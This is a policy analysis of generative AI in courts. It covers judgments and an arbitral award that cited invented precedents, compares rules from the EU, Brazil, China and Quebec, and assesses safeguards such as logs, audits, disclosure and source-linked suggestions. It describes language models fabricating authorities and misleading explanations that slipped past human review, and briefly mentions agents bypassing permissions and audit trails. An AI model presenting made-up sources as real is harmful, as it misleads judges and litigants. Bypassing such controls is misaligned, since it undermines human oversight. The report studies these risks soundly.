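In Brazil, Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the state of Acre, signed a judgment that attributed invented precedents to the Superior Court of Justice. The losing lawyer noticed and reported it to the regional inspectorate of the federal courts, according to *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT* (Neri, 2023). Rodrigues said a "trusted advisor" had written the ruling with help from AI, according to *Brazil judge under probe for AI errors in ruling* (ABS-CBN News), so he may never have seen the prompt that produced the false precedents.

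The inspector described the incident to the region's judges in *Circular Coger 33* (Guedes, 2023) and, as Neri recounts, advised them against using tools that the courts had not approved. In November 2023, the National Council of Justice summoned Rodrigues to explain himself. Its inquiry concerned his conduct as a judge, not whether the judgment was valid. No published outcome is known.

The clearest ruling on invented authorities comes from Quebec, where private law is codified, while the rest of Canada follows the common law. It concerns an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose awards bind the parties much as a judgment does. In August 2025, the arbitrator dismissed a claim for payment against the public health agency Santé Québec. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the arbitrator's analysis cited three court cases, an academic article and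 an arbitral award, none of which existed, as well as a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point.

Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the arbitral award in April 2026, in *ARIHQ c. Santé Québec* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026). According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, reliance on authorities that did not exist had undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and the use of AI was not itself the issue. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) reports that the court found that the invented cases were central to the reasoning and that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the drafting of his reasons to a third party.

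Sheehan thus inferred delegation from the text of the award, whereas Chubut's highest court refused to infer it from a leftover line. This difference can be defended because someone may copy a chatbot's wording after checking every argument in it, but cannot have read a case that does not exist.

Quebec may soon have to decide what happens when a judge's own ruling cites invented cases. In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported on a commercial fraud judgment of more than $120 million. According to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites invented Supreme Court of Canada rulings, but nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. CFJC Today reports that the controversy added urgency to the guidelines on generative AI that Quebec's courts have since issued for their judges.

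Even if the allegation is true, the arbitration ruling would not settle the appeal. A court reviewing an arbitral award can only annul it or let it stand, because it may not re-examine the merits. An appeal court, however, can disregard the false citations and ask whether the remaining law and evidence support the result.

### One judgment under four approaches

The loan dispute from Shenzhen shows how far these approaches differ. Suppose a judge decides that the borrower owes 180,000 yuan, has a language model draft sound reasons, checks them and issues the judgment without mentioning the model.

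| Approach | Would the judgment stand? |
|---|---|
| Colombia's Constitutional Court | Yes, because the judge decided first, but the Court would criticise the lack of transparency |
| The appeal chamber in Esquel | Probably not, if somebody discovered the use of AI |
| Chubut's highest court | Yes, because the stated reasons are sound |
| Quebec's Superior Court (arbitration) | Yes, because the authorities are real |

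A judge might instead ask the model who should win, accept its answer without further thought, and write the reasons herself. This would be much closer to letting a machine decide. It would fail the Colombian test, and Chubut's highest court also insists that the decision must be the judge's own. But the judgment would contain no leftover line or false precedent to reveal the model's role, and in Chubut the secrecy of deliberation would prevent anyone from investigating how she reached it. Courts are therefore most likely to catch AI use in drafting, where it displaces the judge less than it would in the decision itself.

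Of these courts, only the Esquel chamber treated undisclosed use of AI as a reason to annul a judgment. Its rule would have given judges a strong incentive to disclose. After the reversal, a judge in Chubut who doesn't disclose using AI risks discipline at most, and only if somebody finds out. The Colombian judge, however, was open about using ChatGPT and had to justify it before the country's highest constitutional court.

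None of these rulings depended on whether the parties could respond to the AI material before the decision. In Colombia, the chatbot's answers first appeared in the appeal judgment, when it was too late for the insurer to comment, and the Court still found no violation. Hernán Dal Verme, the third appeal judge in Esquel, argued that after a conviction, a defendant cannot effectively contest it without knowing how the judge used AI to reject his arguments.

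The parties' right to respond applies differently to law and to facts. Because the court is supposed to know the law, a judge may apply an article that neither party mentioned. Some codes limit this. Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, for example, generally requires the judge to warn a party who has evidently overlooked a decisive point. The same rules should apply whether the judge found the point in a commentary or with a chatbot. But if she asks the chatbot for a fact, such as the usual rent for a flat, the parties need a chance to dispute the answer, as they would with figures taken from similar cases.

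### Articles that exist but do not fit

The losing lawyer in Brazil was able to expose the false precedents without winning an argument about the law, because anyone can check in a database whether a cited case exists. The losing side also has a strong reason to check, but doing so can take time. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* reports Sheehan's warning that invented citations often have all the features of genuine ones, and that the parties and the court waste hours searching for them.

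A real source passes that first check even if it is badly chosen. Somebody had to read the labour tribunal decision cited in the Quebec award and compare it with the arbitrator's text to find out that it did not support his point.

In a subtler example, ChatGPT's answer to the Colombian judge cited Law 1753 of 2015 as exempting autistic children from the payments. That law exists, but it is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018. The Corte Constitucional de Colombia based the exemption on two other laws, from 2011 and 2013, and on a decree from 2022. ChatGPT 3.5's training data largely ended in 2021, so it could hardly have included the decree. The judge had written that AI output needs checking before use, yet the reference to Law 1753 remained in the judgment. It did no harm, since the boy was entitled to the exemption anyway.

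A missing provision is even harder to notice. If both the judge and the buyer's lawyer in the used-car case forgot section 437, on defects, perhaps nobody would raise it on appeal.

Better software may remove invented citations, which are the easiest errors to catch. But a tool limited to existing articles of law can still suggest the wrong one or omit the right one, so fewer invented citations would not prove that judges were receiving better suggestions.

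### From known failures to failure rates

These cases establish that AI errors get past judges and into signed judgments. They also show how much depends on luck, since an appeal court in Chubut found the problem only because a judge forgot to delete a line. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because the number of known cases depends on three things:

known failures = AI-assisted judgments × share with a serious AI error × share of those errors that somebody detects and reports

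BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports that the administrative courts of Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, drafted 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. The number of failures the public hears about depends on both how often AI errors occur and how often someone detects them. If one in 100 of the AI-assisted rulings contained a serious AI error and someone detected one error in 35, the public would hear of about one failure. The result would be the same if only one ruling in 1,000 contained such an error but someone detected about one error in three.

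In most courts, the number of AI-assisted judgments is unknown. By 2024, several judges of Quebec's Superior Court were using AI tools personally and without oversight, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (Superior Court of Québec, 2026). Outsiders can't tell which judgments, if any, those tools influenced.

Larger counts have the same limits. National Magazine reports that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. Many came from lawyers or people representing themselves, so the total is weak evidence about judges. It may also rise because courts check more carefully, and it leaves out real cases cited for the wrong point.

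Río Negro's courts know which rulings involved AI, so they could estimate their error rate. Independent lawyers could check a random sample of those rulings for false citations and poorly chosen or missing articles, and do the same for rulings written without AI. As with Shanghai's 206 system, the comparison would need to account for differences in the type and difficulty of the cases.

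## Safeguards in law and in design, and the evidence for them

Checking past judgments for errors, as the courts of Río Negro could do, comes too late for many of the parties. Lawmakers and court administrators have therefore written rules for the tools and for the judges who use them. Nearly all of these rules require a human judge to decide. They differ on what the judge, the court and the developer must do to ensure this, and on whether anyone can enforce the requirement.

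### The European Union's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists these, including systems that help courts with legal research, with interpreting the law and the facts, or with applying the law to a particular case. Tools that suggest provisions, retrieve similar cases or draft reasons all appear to fit this wording, while software that only anonymises judgments does not.

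The Act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. One exception covers preparatory tasks, but a developer would probably struggle to claim it for a tool that only lists possibly relevant articles, because the annex expressly mentions legal research. Another covers software that detects deviations from earlier decisions, as long as it is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. A deviation warning that appears after the judge has completed her draft comes close to this description. Europe might therefore regulate deviation warnings, the kind of tool that puts the most pressure on judges in China, more lightly than a search engine for statutes.

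Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, make it keep logs, and meet standards of accuracy and security. A court that uses such a system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. The court must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and tell people when it assists in a decision about them.

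Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Úlehlová (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Civil Judicial Proceedings* that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Úlehlová concludes that the Act rules out decisions that no human can reconsider. But the article concerns judges' ability to reject suggestions, and they may never use it.

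None of these duties applies to court tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply to systems listed in the annex from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

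Each member state must name an authority to supervise these systems. Úlehlová expects the Czech data protection office to share this role with the justice ministry. The Act forbids these authorities from interfering with judicial work. They can test a tool and demand its documentation, but only an appeal court can decide whether a judge relied on it too heavily in a particular case.

### Brazil separates searching from concluding

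Brazil already has binding rules. *Resolution No. 615/2025* (National Council of Justice, 2025) classifies a system as high-risk if it assesses evidence or forms "conclusive judgments about the application of legal norms or precedents" to the facts of a case. Finding relevant precedents, detecting deviations from the usual pattern of decisions, and drafting text that a judge supervises and finalises are low-risk.

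In the loan dispute from Shenzhen, software that listed the article on interest taken in advance would probably be low-risk under these rules. Software that concluded that the article applied and set the debt at 180,000 yuan would be high-risk. The distinction makes sense because supplying a conclusion leaves the judge less to do. But the Tsinghua experiment suggests that a list of cases can change a sentence even if it includes no conclusion. The resolution also counts preparatory work for a high-risk activity as low-risk, which gives courts considerable room to classify a system as low-risk. The court that develops or buys a system classifies it, although a national committee can change the classification.

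Before using a high-risk system, a court must explain its purpose in plain language and record how much human supervision contributed to its results. It must also arrange regular audits and publish the findings of an impact assessment. Judges may not use private language models for high-risk purposes. Courts must report incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or services within 72 hours.

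The national committee monitors compliance and can report problems to an authority with disciplinary powers, but it cannot discipline anyone itself. Only the members from the courts, the judicial training schools and the council itself can vote. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats and may speak, so the people most likely to suffer from a bad suggestion are heard but have no vote.

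### Guidance from China, Quebec and international bodies

In its 2022 opinions on AI, China's Supreme People's Court stated that AI may not decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is for reference only, and users may decline AI help or stop using it at any time. The opinions also encourage courts to improve their deviation warnings. A judge may therefore be free to ignore a suggestion while her superiors still receive alerts about her judgments.

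The Shenzhen guidelines concern AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. An agent preparing the loan case might search for rulings, calculate the interest and draft a summary without waiting for instructions in between. SRIBD lists four things that courts should not do:

- delegate the power to decide or approve to an agent
- supply an agent with data that nobody has cleaned, anonymised and reviewed
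- let an agent use components that have not passed a security and compliance check
- bypass built-in controls such as permissions and audit trails

The ban on unchecked components addresses a problem particular to agents. If an agent used a faulty interest calculator, the judge might see only the final figure and never learn which component produced it.

Quebec is much stricter. The chief judges of its four levels of court signed *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Quebec's courts, 2026) on 31 August. The guidelines advise judges against using generative AI for legal reasoning, evaluating evidence, deciding the outcome or drafting reasons. They are presented as recommendations, but one clause is worded as a prohibition on using AI if the purpose or effect is to formulate the reasons for a decision.

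Judges may still use AI to correct the language of their own texts, except draft judgments. They may also use it to put facts they have already identified in chronological order, to summarise a document without interpreting it, or to find information in a specific document. So a Quebec judge could ask AI where a long statute mentions notice periods, but not which law governs the notice in her case.

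Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, supports keeping AI out of legal reasoning but considers the permitted uses unworkable. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), he argues that a purely descriptive summary wastes AI's ability to point out inconsistencies. The Shenzhen judge who credited software with spotting contradictions in loan agreements would probably agree. But deciding which inconsistencies matter can be part of assessing a witness's credibility, which gives the Quebec courts a reason for caution. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the courts also point out that judges have no approved, secure tool yet.

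The guidelines are hard to reconcile with a pilot project at Quebec's Superior Court. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported that about 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* describes the pilot as intended to support judges, not to automate legal reasoning. If the AI does no legal reasoning, it can draft little of a judgment beyond the facts and the history of the case.

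The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in courts sets out five principles: fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and control by the user. UNESCO's guidelines for courts call for human oversight and transparency. Neither text is binding, but legislators and courts can borrow from them.

| Text | Is it binding? | Who checks compliance? | How does it treat provision suggestion? |
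|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for court tools from December 2027 | National authorities | Probably high-risk |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Yes | A national committee and the courts themselves | Low-risk, unless the tool reaches a conclusion |
| China's 2022 opinions | As court policy | The court hierarchy | Allowed for reference |
| Shenzhen guidelines | No | Each court that adopts them | Allowed as assistance |
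| Quebec guidelines | No, despite some strict wording | Mainly the judge | Advised against |
| Council of Europe charter | No | Nobody | Allowed under the judge's control |

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

A court can reduce anchoring by hiding a suggestion until the judge has recorded her own view. The judge in the theft case would enter her own figure of eight months, and the screen would then show her the suggested 14. If the system suggests provisions, she would first list the articles she considers relevant.

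Shenzhen's drafting routine follows a similar order. Quebec's guidelines come with an optional checklist for judges, which covers whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This approach has some indirect support from the experiment with Chinese judges, in which those who wrote their reasons before deciding were less influenced by irrelevant material. But the experiment did not involve software, so it does not show how firmly a judge would hold to eight months after a tool suggested 14.

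The recorded view would also let a court measure the tool's influence. If the judge moves from eight months to eleven, the court can see the three-month change, but it would still have to find out whether the suggestion misled her or drew her attention to an aggravating fact she had missed.

Recording a view first could also make the tool less useful. A judge who has already committed herself to sections 123 and 826 in the used-car case may be reluctant to admit that she forgot section 437. A busy judge may type in a few words just to unlock the suggestion. If she has already read a summary by the same software, as in Shenzhen, her first view is not fully independent. Courts should keep these first views away from the people who decide on promotions, or judges may record whatever looks safest.

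### Showing contrary and minority cases

Úlehlová warns that search tools can cause "tunnel vision" by leaving out less common but still relevant decisions. A tool could counter this, and also slow entrenchment, by grouping results by how courts read the provision. In the dispute about leaving a lease early, the judge would see the best-reasoned ruling for each reading, along with how many courts had adopted that reading and at what level.

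In the Tsinghua experiment, mixed lists generally led to shorter sentences than harsh ones, but students who saw mixed lists agreed less about the robbery. Leaving an unsettled question open may therefore make decisions somewhat less consistent.

The software also has to recognise which cases are contrary, which can be a matter of interpretation. In a Dutch study described below, two language models cited the same precedent in the same dispute and drew opposite conclusions from it. A tool might give a badly reasoned ruling from one district court the same prominence as a settled line of supreme court decisions. Showing how many courts are on each side, and at what level, would help with that.

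### Telling the parties and letting them respond

Disclosure addresses the risk that a suggestion influences the outcome without the losing side knowing. It works best before the hearing. Suppose the court in the used-car case sends both sides the tool's list of provisions and gives them a week to comment. The buyer's lawyer can reply in one sentence that section 437 is missing. If she learns about the list only from the judgment, she has to appeal to raise the point.

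Early disclosure also reveals less about the judge's thinking. The parties can infer little about who will win from a list of possible provisions, but they would learn the outcome from a request to draft reasons for dismissing the claim. Courts could therefore disclose legal research to the parties without revealing the judges' deliberations, which the highest court in Chubut was anxious to protect.

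Rules differ on whether courts must disclose their use of AI. The AI Act will require courts to inform people when a high-risk system assists in a decision about them, and in some cases to explain the system's role. Brazil lets judges decide whether to mention generative AI in a judgment, but its courts must tell the public in general terms how they use AI. Úlehlová wants every AI-generated decision to be labelled as such, even if a judge has reviewed it.

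A general notice that "this court may use AI" would give the buyer's lawyer nothing specific to respond to. Even a full list may be of little use to someone without a lawyer, who may not know what is missing. Judges may also worry that they will lose respect if they disclose that they use AI. If all judges disclosed it routinely, at least none would be at a disadvantage for being the only one to admit it.

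### Giving the defence the same tool

Disclosure alone may not be enough when defence lawyers have no access to the tool, as with Shanghai's 206 system. If a lawyer could use the same version with the same data, she could add a missing fact, such as the victim's forgiveness, and see whether a predicted sentence of three to five years changed. She could also test whether an irrelevant detail, such as her client's occupation, affected the prediction.

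Brazil's resolution gives the bar association and public defenders access to audit reports and to information about how courts configure their systems, but it does not clearly entitle them to run the systems themselves. Developers may resist broader access because they want to protect trade secrets, but a court could let lawyers submit test cases without showing them the code.

Equal access may not benefit all parties equally. Úlehlová points out that a party who lacks digital skills may be at a disadvantage against a more skilled opponent, and suggests that Czech courts could appoint a representative for the less skilled party. Access could also make anchoring worse. If the prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge have all seen a range of "three to five years", they may negotiate within it without asking whether it is right.

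### Linking each suggestion to its source

A judge can check a suggestion more easily if the software shows the passage it is based on. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in the United States, a common-law country. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the defendant has not responded. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt collection cases each year, and its staff spend about four minutes checking each one.

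The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the claimant sued in time. The software first extracts relevant quotes and tables from the case file, then confirms that they appear there. It writes a recommendation only after this step, with links to the highlighted passages. This order prevents the model from inventing a quote to support an answer it has already given.

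After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews involved the assistant, and the researchers assigned the students at random. Students with the assistant judged about 94 percent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 percent without it, and took 26 percent less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone avoided.

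The assistant helped more with some defects than others. When a claimant had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defective requests, while those without it caught 11. For defects in the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19, and those without it caught 13. Much of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms.

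The students saw recommendations and citations together, so the trial cannot show how much the citations contributed. Worledge and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues tested AI highlighting and AI summaries separately. Among 206 law students, highlighting cut the time needed to review legal complaints by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Worledge and colleagues also cite research that found free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers, while checkable evidence tends to reduce this reliance.

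These results are encouraging for tools that check facts in a file. A judge can use a highlighted payment date to check whether the claimant sued in time, but to decide whether a highlighted article is the right one, the judge still has to compare each of its conditions with the facts. For the car buyer, a useful link to section 437 would list its conditions, including a sale and a defect, next to the evidence for each. It would also help to show the conditions for which the tool had found no evidence.

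### A bankruptcy rule that a judge can inspect

Writing a legal provision as a set of rules lets a judge see how its conditions lead to the result. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) does this for article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which lets the person managing a bankrupt estate undo earlier transactions that harmed creditors. For example, a director might take over the company car and, instead of paying, cancel a loan he says he made to the company. If the company goes bankrupt a few months later, he has recovered his money in full, but the car is no longer available to help pay the other creditors.

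The core of the rule is a short formula:

transaction can be undone = legal act AND voluntary AND harm to creditors AND debtor knew or should have known AND (company received nothing in return OR other party knew or should have known)

A programmer and legal experts wrote the rules together in Catala, a programming language for legislation that keeps the code next to the text of the statute. The rules handle dates and exceptions. For example, the law presumes that the parties to certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy knew of the harm unless they prove otherwise. Language models answer the less definite questions, such as whether the transaction was voluntary, using earlier judgments from a collection of 846. A judge who disagreed with one answer could change it from "yes" to "no" and see whether the result changed.

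Boven and colleagues tested three language models on ten mostly difficult cases. The system reached the same result as the court in six or seven of them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on voluntariness and harm, but no higher than 0.25 on what the parties knew. Giving the models five or ten earlier judgments instead of none made no clear difference to the scores, but it made the answers easier to check. In one case, a model cited a ruling that the court had also mentioned.

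One error shows both the value and the limits of this design. A model's explanation placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. The hand-written rules compared the dates and correctly did not apply the presumption, but the mistake remained in the explanation. A judge who read only the explanation would have received a false account of how the system reached its result.

The design therefore makes part of the reasoning reliable and shows the judge which questions remain open. Those questions are often the ones in dispute, and the judge still depends on a language model for them.

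### Logs that somebody can use

Without a record, nobody could establish what the judge in Esquel had asked a chatbot. A useful log would store the question, the answer, the version of the model and the time. Brazil requires courts to record automatically when generative AI helps with a judicial document, and to display which models and versions they use. If two identical cases a year apart received different suggestions, the version history might explain why.

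Records also have to last as long as the dispute. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an appeal may still be pending then. Brazilian courts must normally keep copies of the data behind important versions of a model. If storing everything becomes impractical, they may delete a dataset one year after it falls out of use, although a dispute can easily last longer than that.

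Judges can avoid a court's log by using a chatbot on their own phone. Brazil requires judges who buy AI tools for their work to report periodically on how they use them, but this relies on judges to report honestly. An intrusive log could push judges towards private tools, especially if superiors use it to monitor them, as court managers in Jiangxi can. A court could reduce this risk by publishing only overall figures and letting an appeal court open an individual record when a party gives a good reason.

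### Outside audits and training

Audits can find errors that no single judge would notice, such as a tool regularly missing the same legal article. The AI Act will mostly let developers of court tools assess their own compliance. Brazil requires regular audits of high-risk systems. But a court may not want to publicise the failures of a system it runs, so it matters who chooses the auditor.

The Los Angeles project shows that an audit should compare a tool's output with a separate legal review of the cases, not just with the court's decisions. Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to examine 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The students found that a serious defect should have prevented the judgment in 4 percent of the cases, and that the court should have awarded less in 10 percent. An audit that treated the court's decisions as correct would have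 given a perfect score to a tool that approved every default judgment.

They also replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggested different races and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This result is reassuring for this tool, but the questions it answered were largely factual, and Hu and colleagues found clear bias when language models proposed prison sentences. Auditors need to repeat such tests whenever the court changes the model. They should also test judges working with the tool, because even a good tool can lead people to check less carefully.

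Training is meant to counter automation bias. Brazil makes it a condition for using private language models, and under the Quebec guidelines, judges are expected to recognise invented citations, bias and anchoring. Training clearly affects how much judges use a tool. In Pakistan, judges with specific training sent many more prompts than those with access alone. It is less certain whether training also makes judges more critical, since the students in Los Angeles still accepted some wrong recommendations after their 80 minutes of training. Practice on cases with planted errors would probably teach more than a lecture on automation bias, because judges would find out which mistakes they miss.

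### Does the judge really decide?

The main objection to all these rules is that requiring a human to decide means little if the human almost always agrees with the software. A judge who has the power to reject a suggestion, the duty to check it and full responsibility for the result may still approve every suggestion, in which case the software has in effect made the decision.

A court cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone whether a judge's oversight works, because frequent agreement may just mean that the tool is good. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. A judge who checked perfectly would still accept 950, or 95 percent. A judge who accepted 98 percent might have caught 20 of the 50 errors, or might have rejected 20 correct suggestions and caught none. The court needs to know how many of the wrong suggestions she rejected, which it can find out by deliberately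 planting some.

The Los Angeles trial roughly indicates how much human review adds. The assistant alone judged about 93 percent of the requirements correctly, and students using it judged 94 percent correctly, a small difference that could be due to chance. On one requirement, whether the request matched the complaint, the students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone. But students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, and each correction matters to a defendant whose wages are at stake.

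Defenders of human oversight also argue that judges have a reason to check the tool's output because they are responsible for errors. The Quebec guidelines state that "no error can be attributed to the tool used". This argument is only partly convincing, because many errors never come to light. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors and judges in Shanghai could blame the algorithm, which made following it seem safer than departing from it.

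Courts can change that incentive by making it easy to disagree. Brazil's resolution does not oblige judges to adopt a suggestion, and the Quebec checklist includes the question of whether a judge can reject one without justifying the rejection. Some Chinese courts make disagreement harder by requiring judges to justify deviations to their leadership. A judge should explain her decision to the parties, but she should not have to explain to her superiors why she disagreed with the software.

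A judge also needs time to disagree with the assistant. The students in Los Angeles had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff average four minutes. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether experienced staff still catch most of the assistant's mistakes at their normal pace, and whether they check less as they get used to the assistant.
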